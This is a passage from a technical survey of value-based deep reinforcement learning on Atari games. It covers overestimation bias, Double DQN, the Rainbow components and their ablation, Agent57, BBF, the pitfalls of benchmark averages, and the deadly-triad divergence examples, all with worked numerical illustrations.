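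Here arg max is the action with the highest value. In the example with 18 equal actions, A will choose an action that it overestimates. But B learned from different steps, so its error for that action is as likely to be negative as positive, and the average bias is zero.

When the actions differ in value, the method underestimates the highest value. Suppose one action is worth 1, another is worth 0, and all errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. Table A then ranks the worse action first one time in eight. B evaluates whichever action A chose, so the average estimate is 7/8, or 0.125 too low. The ordinary maximum would be only about 0.042 too high on average. Van Hasselt proved that the double estimate can't be too high on average if both tables are unbiased, though he didn't claim that the method removes all bias. He also proved that the tabular version still converges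 to the optimal values.

Double DQN adapts the idea to a network. DQN already has two sets of weights, the current ones, θ, and the older copy in the target network, θ⁻. The two targets differ in a single symbol:

$$y_{\text{DQN}} = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-);\,\theta^-\big)$$

$$y_{\text{Double DQN}} = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\,\theta^-\big)$$

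DQN and Double DQN both use the target network's value for the next action. DQN also uses the target network to choose that action, while Double DQN uses the current network. In the update worked through earlier, the reward was 1 and the target network predicted 2.6, 2.0, 1.9 and 2.2 for the four actions, so DQN's target was 1 + 0.99 × 2.6 = 3.574. If the current network gives the fourth action its highest value, Double DQN uses the target network's 2.2 for that action, and the target falls to 1 + 0.99 × 2.2 = 3.178. With the same two networks, Double DQN's target can never be higher than DQN's, because DQN always uses the target network's highest value.

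The separation is incomplete because the target network is an older copy of the current one. If the network overrated an action when the agent made the copy, it may well still overrate it. It will then choose that action, and the copy will also give it an inflated value. Right after each copy, the two networks are identical, so Double DQN and DQN compute the same target. The two networks also don't learn from separate experience, which van Hasselt considered important in the table version. Van Hasselt and colleagues accepted these limitations because the method needed no extra network and allowed a comparison with DQN in which only the target changed. In a tuned version, they tripled the interval between copies to keep the networks different for longer.

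### Comparing predictions with returns

To test whether DQN's values were too high, van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN and Double DQN with the settings of the 2015 DQN paper. At regular intervals they let each agent play for 125,000 steps and averaged the highest predicted value in every state it visited. After training, they ran each agent's best policy for several episodes, calculated the discounted return it earned from each visited state, and averaged those returns. If the predictions were accurate, the two averages would agree at the end of training.

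The return in this comparison must use the same discount and clipped rewards as training. If an agent starting from a given state collects a clipped reward of 1 after 10 steps, another after 50 steps and nothing else, its return with a discount of 0.99 is 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99⁵⁰, or about 1.51, however many points the game awards. A prediction of 4 for that state is too high by about 2.5.

DQN overestimated values in all 49 Atari games, by varying amounts, even though the deterministic games and flexible network should have favoured accurate estimates. In the plotted examples, Double DQN's predictions ended much closer to the returns it earned, and those returns were often higher than DQN's.

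The most extreme cases were Asterix and Wizard of Wor, where Van Hasselt and colleagues needed a logarithmic scale to plot DQN's estimates. Scores fell as the estimates rose. Off-policy learning with a neural network can be unstable for other reasons, so the timing alone doesn't show that the maximum in DQN's target caused the problem. They pointed out that Double DQN, which changes only the target, was much more stable on the same games, and concluded that overestimation was the cause. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because Double DQN's target is never higher than DQN's for the same networks, and so may also slow a runaway rise with another cause.

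The measurement has limits of its own. It tests predictions about the agent's policy, not about the best possible policy, so an agent that plays badly and predicts its poor returns correctly would pass. An average can hide errors that cancel out. The comparison also covers only the actions the agent takes. If the agent rates an action at 3 and the action is really worth 8, it rarely takes it, and the error stays invisible. (This problem is worse for agents that learn only from records.)

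### Better scores, and an objection

Comparing the agent's scores with and without the correction tests whether overestimation harms its play. The table gives human-normalised scores over the 49 games. In the first test, each episode began with the agent doing nothing for up to 30 steps. In the second, each episode began at one of 100 points taken from a human expert's play, which makes memorised moves less useful.

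| Starting points | Summary | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 idle steps, 5 minutes of play | Median | 93.5% | 114.7% |
| Up to 30 idle steps, 5 minutes of play | Mean | 241.1% | 330.3% |
| Human play, up to 30 minutes | Median | 47.5% | 88.4% |
| Human play, up to 30 minutes | Mean | 122.0% | 273.1% |

Both agents used settings that Mnih and colleagues had chosen for DQN, so the comparison, if anything, favored DQN. The tuned version of Double DQN reached a median of 116.7% from human starts, although it also explored less and had a slightly different output layer. Some games showed large gains in the first test, with Asterix rising from 70% to 180% and Road Runner from 233% to 617%. The size of the benefit depends on the rest of the agent, and it was small in Rainbow, a later agent that combines Double DQN with five other additions.

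Van Hasselt and colleagues argued that overestimation can harm play because, in practice, the errors differ between states and actions, and bootstrapping then spreads false information about which states are better. They agreed that adding the same amount to every Q-value leaves the agent's choices unchanged, and noted that DQN plays Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its values.

For example, one action might lead to a state with 18 options, each truly worth 5, and another to a state with a single option worth 5.5. If the errors are again spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate in the first state averages about 5.89, while the only estimate in the second averages 5.5. The agent will tend to choose the first action, only because the maximum there is taken over more estimates. Each Atari game has a fixed number of actions, but the number with nearly equal values varies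 from moment to moment.

An exploration bonus makes an agent most optimistic about actions it has little experience with, which can help it explore. The overestimation caused by taking a maximum arises from updates, so it can also affect states the agent has visited often. Thrun and Schwartz made this distinction in 1993 and warned that overestimation could keep an agent from learning the best policy.

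### Training two value functions

Double DQN uses only part of Double Q-learning. A decade later, Nagarajan, White and Machado tested the rest in *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025; earlier titled *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*). They trained two value functions on different random samples from the replay memory, and each one's target used the other's evaluation. They compared their agent with Double DQN on 57 Atari games, with five runs per game.

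They measured overestimation much as van Hasselt and colleagues did, by subtracting average returns from average predictions. Double DQN still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, probably because the agents earned no reward there and so learned to predict little or none. The new agent overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and scored better in 47.

The researchers also varied how much of the network the two value functions shared. The last column gives the improvement over Double DQN in the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the human-normalised scores.

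| Parts that are separate | Typical bias | Improvement over Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | Too high, but less than Double DQN's | 31% |
| Last two layers | Lower, often below the true return | 32% |
| Entire network | Lowest, often below the true return | 23% |

Separating the two value functions further lowered the estimates, as the theory predicts, but did not consistently improve play. In a test on 11 games, Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each value function its own replay memory. Overestimation fell again, but the scores of the agent with two full networks dropped substantially. Their explanation is that two networks can't share what they learn about the images, and that with separate memories each value function learns from only half the data.

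The agent made half as many weight updates as Double DQN, which alone could have reduced its overestimation. When the researchers doubled its updates, it still overestimated less than Double DQN. Halving Double DQN's updates did not improve its scores. The results are good evidence that sharing weights sustains overestimation, but they don't support the view that less overestimation always means a better agent.

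### Taking the lower of two estimates

TD3, an algorithm from 2018 for continuous movements such as those of robot joints, takes no maximum over a list of actions. It trains a policy to choose actions that a critic rates highly. The bias returns in another form, because the policy drifts towards actions that the critic happens to overrate. TD3 counters it with two critics and clipped double Q-learning, which uses the lower of their two predictions:

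$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(Q_1(s',a'),\, Q_2(s',a')\big)$$

Here a′ is the action that the policy chooses in the next state. If the critics predict 10 and 14, the target uses 10. Despite the name, this is quite different from Double Q-learning. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that both critics train on the same samples and towards the same target, and neither chooses an action for the other to evaluate. Their errors are likely to be more alike, then, than those of two tables trained on separate data.

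Taking the minimum of the two critics' predictions introduces a bias towards underestimation. For a fixed action, if the critics' errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the lower prediction is too low by 1/3 on average. With γ at 0.99, that would accumulate to about 33 under worst-case assumptions like those that gave 89 for the maximum. How much underestimation remains in practice depends on how strongly the policy favours overrated actions, which raises the estimates. Jiang, Xie and Yang, in *Action Candidate Based Clipped Double Q-learning for Discrete and Continuous Action Tasks*, describe clipped double Q-learning as effective but identify this underestimation as its weakness.

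Underestimation is often less harmful than overestimation, because an agent is not drawn to actions that look worse than they are. But it is harmless only if it is similar across actions. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 11, for which both critics predict 11, and another leads to a state worth 12, for which they predict 10 and 14. The targets use the lower prediction for each state, 11 and 10, so the agent learns to prefer the worse state. The method penalises differences between the critics' predictions, which tend to be greatest where the agent has little experience. If the agent avoids those states, it collects no data to correct its estimates of them.

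### Overestimation triggered by a reward

All these remedies address noise in the estimates. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe another source of inflated values, which they call a self-reinforcing trap. For example, if the agent moves left and receives a reward, the update raises the value of moving left in that state. As in the earlier example of a moving target, it also raises the value of moving left in the similar next state, where moving left may then have the highest value. When the agent replays the step, the target contains this inflated value, which raises the first estimate again.

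If the agent replays one such step repeatedly and the two values move together, each full round replaces Q with r + γQ. With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and a start from 0, the estimate is 1 after one round, about 9.6 after ten and 63 after a hundred. The true value may be only 1, if no further reward follows. The estimate approaches r/(1 − γ), which is 100 here and is also the largest return possible with clipped rewards. In this idealised case, the estimate therefore does not reach soft divergence, in which values exceed any return the task allows but remain finite. Choosing the action with a second network would not necessarily stop the growth, because that network could generalise between the two states in the same way.

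As evidence, Chen and colleagues counted how often the highest-valued action in the next state matched the action the agent had just taken. In the game Alien, which has 18 actions, chance would produce fewer than two matches per sample of 32 steps, and they consistently found more. This fits their account, but accurate values would also produce matches, since a player moving left along a corridor should usually keep moving left. The count, as they define it, also includes every sampled step, while the proposed mechanism applies only to steps with a positive reward.

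Their remedy is to exclude the action just taken from the maximum in the next state whenever the reward was positive. If repeating the action is best, this makes the target too low. They tested the rule by removing it from their agent on four games. The rule clearly helped in Alien, but in Amidar, Bank Heist and Breakout the difference was small, and in some cases the agent did slightly better without it. Chen and colleagues suggest that Alien gives rewards often enough for the loop to cause harm, while in games with sparser rewards some amplification may strengthen a weak signal, but four games are too few to settle this.

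To restrain its predictions during training, the full agent also caps its targets at the highest discounted return along a run in which it always takes its best-rated action. On 26 Atari games, with only 100,000 steps of play in each, it reached a median human-normalised score of 104.5%, the highest of the 12 agents compared. An unknown part of that score comes from other components, including an ensemble of networks and a rule that resets layers whose largest weights have grown out of proportion.

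## Rainbow, Agent57 and BBF: what the later additions contributed

Double DQN changed only the way DQN computes its target. Other researchers changed which steps the agent replays, what its network outputs and how it explores, and most reported higher Atari scores. It was unclear whether combining these changes would also combine their gains. In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) combined Double DQN with five other additions in one agent, then removed the components one at a time to find out which mattered.

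### Replaying surprising steps more often

DQN drew every stored step with equal probability. In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) note that DQN made one update for every four new steps, so it drew each stored step eight times on average before overwriting it. With a memory of a million steps, DQN first replayed a new step about 125,000 steps after storing it, however informative the step was.

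"Prioritized Experience Replay" shows how sampling uniformly from memory can slow learning, using an artificial task in which the agent must pick the right one of two actions n times in a row and any mistake ends the episode. Random play reaches the reward with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or once in 65,536 attempts if n is 16, so the memory holds a few successes among many nearly identical failures. An agent that always replayed whichever step would most reduce its overall error learned exponentially faster than one that sampled uniformly.

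No real agent can know in advance which step that is. Prioritised replay uses the size of the last error, |δ|, as a substitute, where δ is the target minus the prediction. It draws step i with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon$$

The small constant ε keeps every step's probability above zero, and α sets how strongly sampling favors steps with large errors; α = 0 gives uniform sampling. New steps enter the memory with the highest priority so far. Suppose the memory holds four steps with errors of 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.0625, and α is 0.5. The agent then draws them with probabilities of about 44%, 22%, 22% and 11%.

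Oversampling some steps biases the average that the network learns. If a stored action usually earns 0 and occasionally earns 10, replaying the 10 more often makes the action look better than it is. The agent therefore multiplies each update by a weight proportional to (1/P(i))^β, scaled so that the largest weight is 1. With β at 1, the four steps have weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The most surprising step is replayed four times as often as the least surprising one, but each of its updates counts a quarter as much, so the two have equal influence on average, as they would under uniform sampling. The network still learns from the surprising step in many small updates, recomputing the error each time. Schaul and colleagues raised β to 1 only gradually, because they expected a small bias to do little harm while the policy was still changing.

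Prioritised replay improved the median human-normalised score of a tuned Double DQN from 111% to 128% on 57 games, and the agent learned about twice as fast. Its weakness is that randomness causes errors that learning cannot remove. If an action earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, the correct prediction is 0.5 and the error is always 0.5, so the agent keeps replaying the step even when it has nothing left to learn from it.

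### Separating the state's value from the action's

In many states the choice of action hardly matters. In Enduro, for example, steering makes little difference when no car is near. An ordinary DQN still has to learn a separate value for each action, and each update has a target for only one of them.

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the upper part of the network into two streams. One outputs a single number V(s) for the state, and the other outputs an advantage A(s, a) for each action, which is how much better or worse the action is than the rest. The network combines them into Q-values:

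$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')$$

Here m is the number of actions. Without the last term, the split between state value and advantages would be arbitrary. For example, a state value of 2 with advantages of 1, 0 and −1 gives the same Q-values as a state value of 10 with advantages of −7, −8 and −9. Subtracting the average forces the advantages to sum to zero, which makes V(s) the average of the Q-values.

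Because all actions share the state value V, an update that raises one action's Q-value also raises the others. With 18 actions, each of the other 17 rises by about half as much, if we treat V and the advantages as numbers that gradient descent adjusts directly. This is useful when actions have similar values. Wang and colleagues tested the idea in a small maze where they could compute the exact values. With five actions, the duelling and ordinary networks learned at about the same speed. When they added actions that did nothing, bringing the total to 10 or 20, the duelling network learned faster.

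Small errors can also change the ranking of actions when their values are similar. In the submarine game Seaquest, a trained Double DQN predicted an average state value of about 15, while the best and second-best actions differed by only 0.04, so an error of 0.3% can reverse their order. Wang and colleagues argue that a separate advantage stream protects against this.

On Atari, the duelling network beat an ordinary network with roughly the same number of weights on 43 of 57 games. Its median score was 151.5%, against 117.8% for the published Double DQN. But retraining the ordinary network with the same procedure raised its median to 132.6%, mostly because the procedure limited the size of the gradient. When episodes began from points in human play, the medians were 117.1% for the duelling network and 114.1% for the retrained one, so the duelling design added very little on that measure.

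### Using several rewards before bootstrapping

DQN's target contains one real reward and an estimate for everything afterwards. A multi-step target uses n real rewards first:

$$y = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+n}, a';\theta^-)$$

Suppose the agent collects rewards of 1, 0 and 1 over three steps, and the target network's highest value in the state it then reaches is 2.6. With γ at 0.99, the three-step target is

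$$y = 1 + 0.99 \times 0 + 0.99^2 \times 1 + 0.99^3 \times 2.6 \approx 4.50$$

A one-step target would include the later reward only if the estimate for the next state already reflected it. In the corridor of ten states, three-step targets would change the first state's estimate by the third copy of the target network, instead of the ninth at the earliest with one-step targets.

Multi-step targets also reduce how much overestimation accumulates. A three-step target takes the maximum only once every three steps, so the worst-case bias falls from about 89, as calculated earlier, to about 29.

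The disadvantage is that the intermediate rewards depend on what an older policy did. If the agent's second action was a random mistake that lost a point, the target for its first action falls by 0.99, even though the current policy would avoid that mistake. One-step Q-learning doesn't have this problem. Longer returns are also noisier. Hessel and colleagues tried one, three and five steps in Rainbow, without correcting for the older policy's actions. Three and five both did well early on, and three was best by the end of training.

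### Predicting the distribution of returns

A Q-value is an average return, so two actions can have the same Q-value even when their possible returns are very different. For example, an action that always gives a return of 2 and an action that gives 0 or 4 with equal probability both have a Q-value of 2.

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to predict the whole distribution of returns. For each action, their agent, C51, outputs probabilities for 51 fixed returns from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4. If a safe action always returns 2 and a risky one returns 0 or 4 with equal probability, C51 should put all the probability on 2 for the safe action and half each on 0 and 4 for the risky one.

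To build a training target, C51 takes the distribution for the best action in the next state, multiplies every return in it by γ and adds the reward. The results seldom coincide with the fixed returns. For example, with a reward of 1, a return of 2.0 becomes 1 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.98, which lies between 2.8 and 3.2. C51 therefore gives 55% of that return's probability to 2.8 and 45% to 3.2, which keeps the average at 2.98. Any return above 10 or below −10 moves to the end of the range. If m is the resulting target distribution and p the network's prediction, the network minimises the cross-entropy

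$$-\sum_{i=1}^{51} m_i \log p_i$$

This is the standard loss for classification, so learning values becomes a matter of predicting which of 51 classes the return will fall into.

C51 chooses the action with the highest average return, so it treats the safe and risky actions equally. A designer could make the agent more cautious by using the same distributions to penalise actions that might return 0, but Bellemare and colleagues left such rules to future work. The distribution describes randomness in the agent's interaction with the game, not the network's uncertainty about the game. In an unfamiliar state, the network can predict a narrow distribution around the wrong return.

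Under the same test, C51 reached a median of 178% on 57 games, compared with 79% for DQN and 118% for Double DQN. The size of the gain is surprising because C51 chooses actions only by their average predicted return. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that a distribution can represent losing and surviving as separate outcomes, whereas their average would describe an outcome that never happens. In Space Invaders, the network gave a substantial probability to a return of 0 for actions that would fire the laser too early and eventually lose the game. They also suggest that predicting many probabilities helps the network learn useful features, and that the classification loss is easier to minimise.

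None of these explanations is well established. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019), theoretical reasons for the method are scarce compared with its experimental success. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) concludes that a better-behaved loss can't fully explain C51's results. In *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) proved convergence for sample-based versions of this kind of learning, but when an agent is also improving its policy, its predicted distribution can keep changing even if the average doesn't. Suppose one action always returns 0 and another returns 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both average 0, and if the agent breaks the tie one way and then the other, its predicted distribution for the preceding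 state keeps switching while the average stays at 0.

### Exploring with noisy weights

An ε-greedy agent acts at random equally often in familiar and unfamiliar states, and each random action is independent of the last. To cross a room, it would have to pick the same direction by chance many times in a row. Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, put the randomness into the network's weights. For an input x, a noisy layer outputs

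$$y = (\mu^w + \sigma^w \odot \varepsilon^w)\,x + \mu^b + \sigma^b \odot \varepsilon^b$$

Here μ and σ are learned numbers, ε^w and ε^b are random noise, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If a weight has μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, and the noise is 0.8, the layer uses 1.4. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q-value, without ε-greedy choices. Because gradient descent also adjusts σ, the network can learn to reduce the noise where it has settled on a good action and keep more of it elsewhere. The designer therefore doesn't have to tune a schedule for ε.

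Fortunato and colleagues argue that a single change to the weights can alter behaviour consistently over many steps. Their DQN version makes limited use of this advantage because it draws new noise before every action. The effect of the noise still depends on the state, unlike ε-greedy's random choices. Noisy networks also do not reward the agent for reaching new states. In tests by Hessel and colleagues, adding noisy networks to DQN raised its median score from 79% to 118%.

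### Rainbow and its ablation

Rainbow builds its target from three observed rewards and the predicted distribution of returns from the state that follows them. As in Double DQN, the current network picks the action with the highest mean return in that state, and the target network supplies that action's distribution. The agent multiplies these returns by γ³, adds the discounted sum of the three rewards, and redistributes the probabilities over C51's 51 fixed values. It samples steps for replay with probability proportional to a power of the loss, whereas ordinary prioritised replay uses the error in the mean return. The network also has duelling streams and noisy layers.

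The table gives median human-normalised scores over 57 games, with the same two kinds of starting point as in the Double DQN tests.

| Agent | Idle starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | 68% |
| Double DQN | 117% | 110% |
| DQN with noisy networks | 118% | 102% |
| Double DQN with prioritised replay | 140% | 128% |
| Double DQN with duelling networks | 151% | 117% |
| C51 | 164% | 125% |
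| Rainbow | 223% | 153% |

Rainbow matched DQN's final median after 7 million frames, when DQN had needed 200 million. At 60 frames a second, this is about 32 hours of play instead of 39 days. After 44 million frames, it had passed the best final result of every other agent in the comparison. Hessel and colleagues used the same settings in every game, though they had tuned some of them by hand. Rainbow's lower score from human starts suggests that some of its skill was specific to the situations it usually reached in its own play. (C51's median of 164% is also lower than the 178% in its original paper, because Hessel and colleagues ran it again themselves.)

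They then trained six versions of Rainbow, each with one component missing. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step returns caused the largest drops in the median. Full Rainbow did better than either of these versions in 53 of the 57 games. Both components speed up the spread of information about rewards, so early learning unsurprisingly suffered without them. Removing multi-step returns also lowered the final scores.

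Removing the distribution of returns had the next largest effect. The agent without it matched full Rainbow for the first 40 million frames and then fell behind, mostly in games where the agent was already near or above human level. Replacing noisy networks with ε-greedy exploration also lowered the median score, with large losses in several games and small gains in others.

Removing duelling networks or Double DQN from Rainbow made little difference to its median score, though either change could help or hurt in particular games. Hessel and colleagues investigated Double DQN by comparing predicted values with discounted returns computed from clipped rewards. The returns were often above 10, the highest value that C51's outputs can represent, so Rainbow without Double DQN underestimated them. Hessel and colleagues suggest that this cap had already countered the usual overestimation, and that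 Double DQN could matter more with a wider range. Three-step returns may also have reduced the need for Double DQN, since they use the maximum less often.

This ablation measures what each component adds when the other five are present. Double DQN raised the median by 38 points when it was the only change to DQN, so Rainbow doesn't show that overestimation is harmless. Two components that solve the same problem can both look useless, because removing either one leaves the other in place. Detecting this would have required removing components in pairs.

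### How Agent57 passed the human benchmark on every game

By 2019 the best agents far outscored the human tester on most Atari games but did very poorly on a few. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) report in *Agent57* that the model-free agent R2D2 exceeded the human benchmark on 52 of 57 games, and that MuZero, which plans with a learned model, did so on 51. Two kinds of game caused most of the difficulty. In Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, a player may need hundreds of actions to find the first reward. In Skiing, the agent receives its score only at the end of the run, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate, so it has to connect a poor result with a mistake it made long before.

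Agent57 builds on R2D2, which differs from Rainbow in two main ways. First, R2D2's network is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal summary from one step to the next and can retain information about things that have left the screen. Second, many copies of the agent, called actors, play at once, each with its own ε. They send sequences of steps to a shared prioritised memory, and a single learner trains on these sequences and sends updated weights back to the actors.

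To find rare rewards, Agent57 uses the novelty bonus of an earlier agent, Never Give Up. The bonus at each step is

$$r^i = r^{\text{episodic}} \cdot \min\{\max\{\alpha, 1\}, 5\}$$

The episodic part is high when the current screen differs from those earlier in the same episode, and it fades quickly as the agent revisits places. The factor α measures novelty over all of training and declines slowly. The bonus is the product of the two, so an episodic part of 0.2 and an α of 3 give 0.6. When α falls below 1, the formula uses 1 instead. The bonus is then 0.2, and the agent still has a reason to move around within an episode after it has seen every screen before.

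An agent that valued a novelty bonus too highly would keep exploring and ignore the score. Never Give Up therefore trained 32 policies with one network, and each policy maximised the game's reward plus β times the bonus. Policies with a high β explored and used a low discount factor γ, while those with a low β pursued the score and used a high γ. Every policy played equally often, which wasted effort in games that needed little exploration. In Surround, where R2D2 achieved the best possible score, Never Give Up did about as well as random play.

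Agent57 adds a controller that chooses one of the 32 policies at the start of each episode. The controller is a bandit algorithm that favours policies that have scored well recently or that it has seldom tried. Each actor has its own controller, which uses only that actor's last 160 episodes, because a policy that does badly early in training may become the best one later. The controller rates policies by undiscounted game score, without the novelty bonus, so seeking novelty improves a policy's rating only if it eventually leads to points.

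The controller also chooses how far ahead the agent looks by selecting a discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9999. A reward 30 seconds away is almost worthless at 0.99, which DQN used, but keeps 96% of its value at 0.9999. The researchers had previously used the same discount factor for all games. Agent57's controller chooses based on which one leads to better scores in the current game.

Two further changes made learning more reliable. Agent57 learns the value of the game's reward and the value of the bonus with separate networks, then combines them:

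$$Q(s,a) = Q^{\text{game}}(s,a) + \beta\, Q^{\text{bonus}}(s,a)$$

Never Give Up used a single network to predict returns from both the game's reward and an added exploration bonus, and training could fail when one reward was much larger, rarer or noisier than the other. Agent57 trains its recurrent network on sequences twice as long as R2D2's, which helped it connect actions with much later results in games such as Solaris.

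With these additions, Agent57 exceeded the human benchmark on all 57 games, but it needed tens of billions of frames. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports Agent57's scores after 1 billion and 90 billion frames, along with those of MEME, a more efficient successor. The table human-normalises some of these scores, using the human and random scores published by Wang and colleagues.

| Game | Agent57, 1 billion frames | Agent57, 90 billion frames | MEME, 200 million frames |
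|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 42% | 3,662% | 592% |
| Asteroids | 4% | 224% | 465% |
| Beam Rider | 10% | 1,712% | 412% |
| Bowling | 8% | 158% | 173% |
| Boxing | 815% | 832% | 831% |

At 60 frames a second, 90 billion frames is about 48 years of play. After 1 billion frames, or about six months, Agent57 was still below the human score on 9 of the first 12 games in alphabetical order. MEME beat the human score on all 12 after 200 million frames, the same number DQN was originally trained on. Agent57 therefore used much more data than necessary.

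### BBF and learning from two hours of play

BBF, short for "Bigger, Better, Faster", is a 2023 agent that reached about human level with two hours of play per game. It used the same 26-game benchmark as Chen and colleagues, which limits agents to 100,000 steps, or 400,000 frames, per game. Rainbow would have collected a fifth of those frames before its first update.

BBF gets more out of its limited data by making many updates for every step of play. At DQN's rate of one update every four steps, an agent would make 25,000 updates in two hours of play. At eight updates per step, it would make 800,000, and with 32 samples in each update it would replay every step 256 times on average. This uses more computation to reduce the amount of experience needed, which is worthwhile wherever real interaction is slow or expensive.

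Raising the number of updates alone tends to fail, because heavy training on early data can leave a network less able to learn from later data, a problem called loss of plasticity. Chen and colleagues review several forms of it. Nikishin and colleagues identified a primacy bias, in which an agent overfits its first experiences and then struggles to adapt. If its first thousand steps include a lucky reward in one corner, hundreds of updates on those steps can shape the network's features around that corner. Sokar and colleagues found that many units in the network become dormant during training. In a common type of unit, the output and gradient are both 0 whenever the input is negative. If the input becomes negative for every screen, gradient descent on the unit's own weights can no longer make it active again.

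Q-learning makes these problems worse because its targets change during training, so the network must keep revising what it has learned. A network that loses plasticity may fit the early, inaccurate targets well but fail to fit the better ones that come later.

BBF counters the bias towards early experience by periodically resetting parts of the network to new random values. The replay memory survives each reset and, at this benchmark's scale, can hold every step the agent has taken, so the network relearns from the whole record, including the later and better play. The many updates per step let it recover quickly. The resets and the heavy reuse of data therefore depend on each other. Chen and colleagues point out that resets can also discard useful structure, and they describe a more selective method, ReDo, that reinitialises only dormant units.

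BBF also has a larger network than earlier agents and trains it on an additional task. The network predicts its own internal representation of later screens from the current screen and the next few actions. In a game with few rewards, most steps provide little information about the return, but every step shows what an action does, so the network can learn from this task even when the score does not change. The prediction resembles a model of the environment, but BBF uses the task only to shape the features from which it predicts Q-values, not to plan.

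Later work has tried to make value learning improve reliably with larger networks and more computation. *Stop Regressing* (2024) extends C51's use of classification, arguing that cross-entropy works better than squared error for training large value networks, even when the agent needs only the average return. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) argues that small experiments can forecast how much data and computation larger ones will need, and that the number of updates per step controls the trade-off between the two. *Beyond the Rainbow* (2024) adds newer components to Rainbow, aiming for strong results on a desktop computer.

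The 2026 agent by Chen and colleagues measures loss of plasticity during training and resets layers when needed, whereas BBF resets on a fixed schedule. Chen and colleagues found that under heavy data reuse, a few weights in a layer can grow very large while most barely change. They track this with a "spike ratio", which measures how concentrated the extreme weights are, and use it to decide when to reset a layer.

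### What average scores leave out

As in the 2013 DQN results, a single game can dominate the mean. Bellemare and colleagues first reported a mean human-normalised score of 1,010% for C51 across 57 games, then corrected it to 701%. The whole difference came from Atlantis, where some test episodes had run past the usual limit of 30 minutes. The Atlantis score fell from 22,824% to 5,199%, which still contributes 91 of the 701 percentage points.

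The median avoids this, but it doesn't reflect how badly an agent does in its worst games. With 57 games, the lowest 28 scores could drop to zero without changing it. The agent that combined prioritised replay with duelling networks had a median of 172%, yet it scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge and less than 1% of the human level in Private Eye. More surprisingly, it scored only 932 points in Seaquest, where the duelling agent scored 50,254 and the one with prioritised replay 26,358. Two additions that each help on their own can interfere with each other in a particular game, even as the median rises.

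A newer agent with a higher average can also do worse in some games. From human starts, Rainbow scored lower than plain DQN in Boxing and Bowling. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues counted the games in which an agent beat the human benchmark to make failures like these visible, although a score of 101% of the benchmark counts the same as one of 5,000%.

Averages over repeated runs can be just as misleading about a single agent. After a billion frames, MEME averaged 87,793 in Bank Heist, with a reported spread of plus or minus 104,612, so a single training run could score far from that average.

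## The deadly triad experiments: when value estimates diverge

In theory, DQN's value estimates could grow without limit. In 1995, Leemon Baird published a small problem in which a similar learner's estimates do. Sutton and Barto attribute the danger to combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which they call the deadly triad. DQN uses all three, but it still learned to play dozens of games.

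### Divergence with one weight

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduces a large set of Atari experiments with a small example of the problem that John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy devised in 1997. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and every reward is 0. The approximator has a single weight, w, and predicts w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. Both states have a true value of 0, so w = 0 would be exactly right.

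Suppose the agent updates only state 1. The target is γ × 2w and the prediction is w, so the error is (2γ − 1)w. With a step size of η, the update is

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(2\gamma - 1)\,w$$

With γ at 0.99 and η at 0.1, each update raises w by 9.8%. After 100 updates, w is about 11,500 times its starting value, even though the problem has no rewards. w also grows, more slowly, for smaller values of γ above 0.5.

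Removing any one ingredient stops the growth. If the agent stores each state's value separately in a table, updating state 1 doesn't change state 2's estimate, so state 1's estimate moves to 0.99 times state 2's and stays there. If the agent learns from whole returns instead of bootstrapping, the target is 0 and w shrinks by 10% per update.

On-policy data also solves the problem, because the agent spends most of its time in state 2, and every update there lowers w. State 2's target is 1.98w and its prediction is 2w, so each update lowers w by only 0.4%, and it takes 24 of them to undo a single update of state 1. Updating both states equally often is not enough, because with small steps w still grows whenever γ is above 5/6.

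Van Hasselt and colleagues then gave the approximator a second adjustable number, u, which starts at 0. The predictions become w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). The values again grow at first but then fall back to 0. While u is 0, state 2's value is twice state 1's, and the 1% discount is too small to offset that. As u rises, the two values become nearly equal. If γ is 0.99 and both states are updated equally often in small steps, w begins to shrink once u passes about 47, when state 2's value is only 2% above state 1's. A slightly more flexible approximator can therefore recover from what looks like divergence.

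### Training 336 versions of DQN

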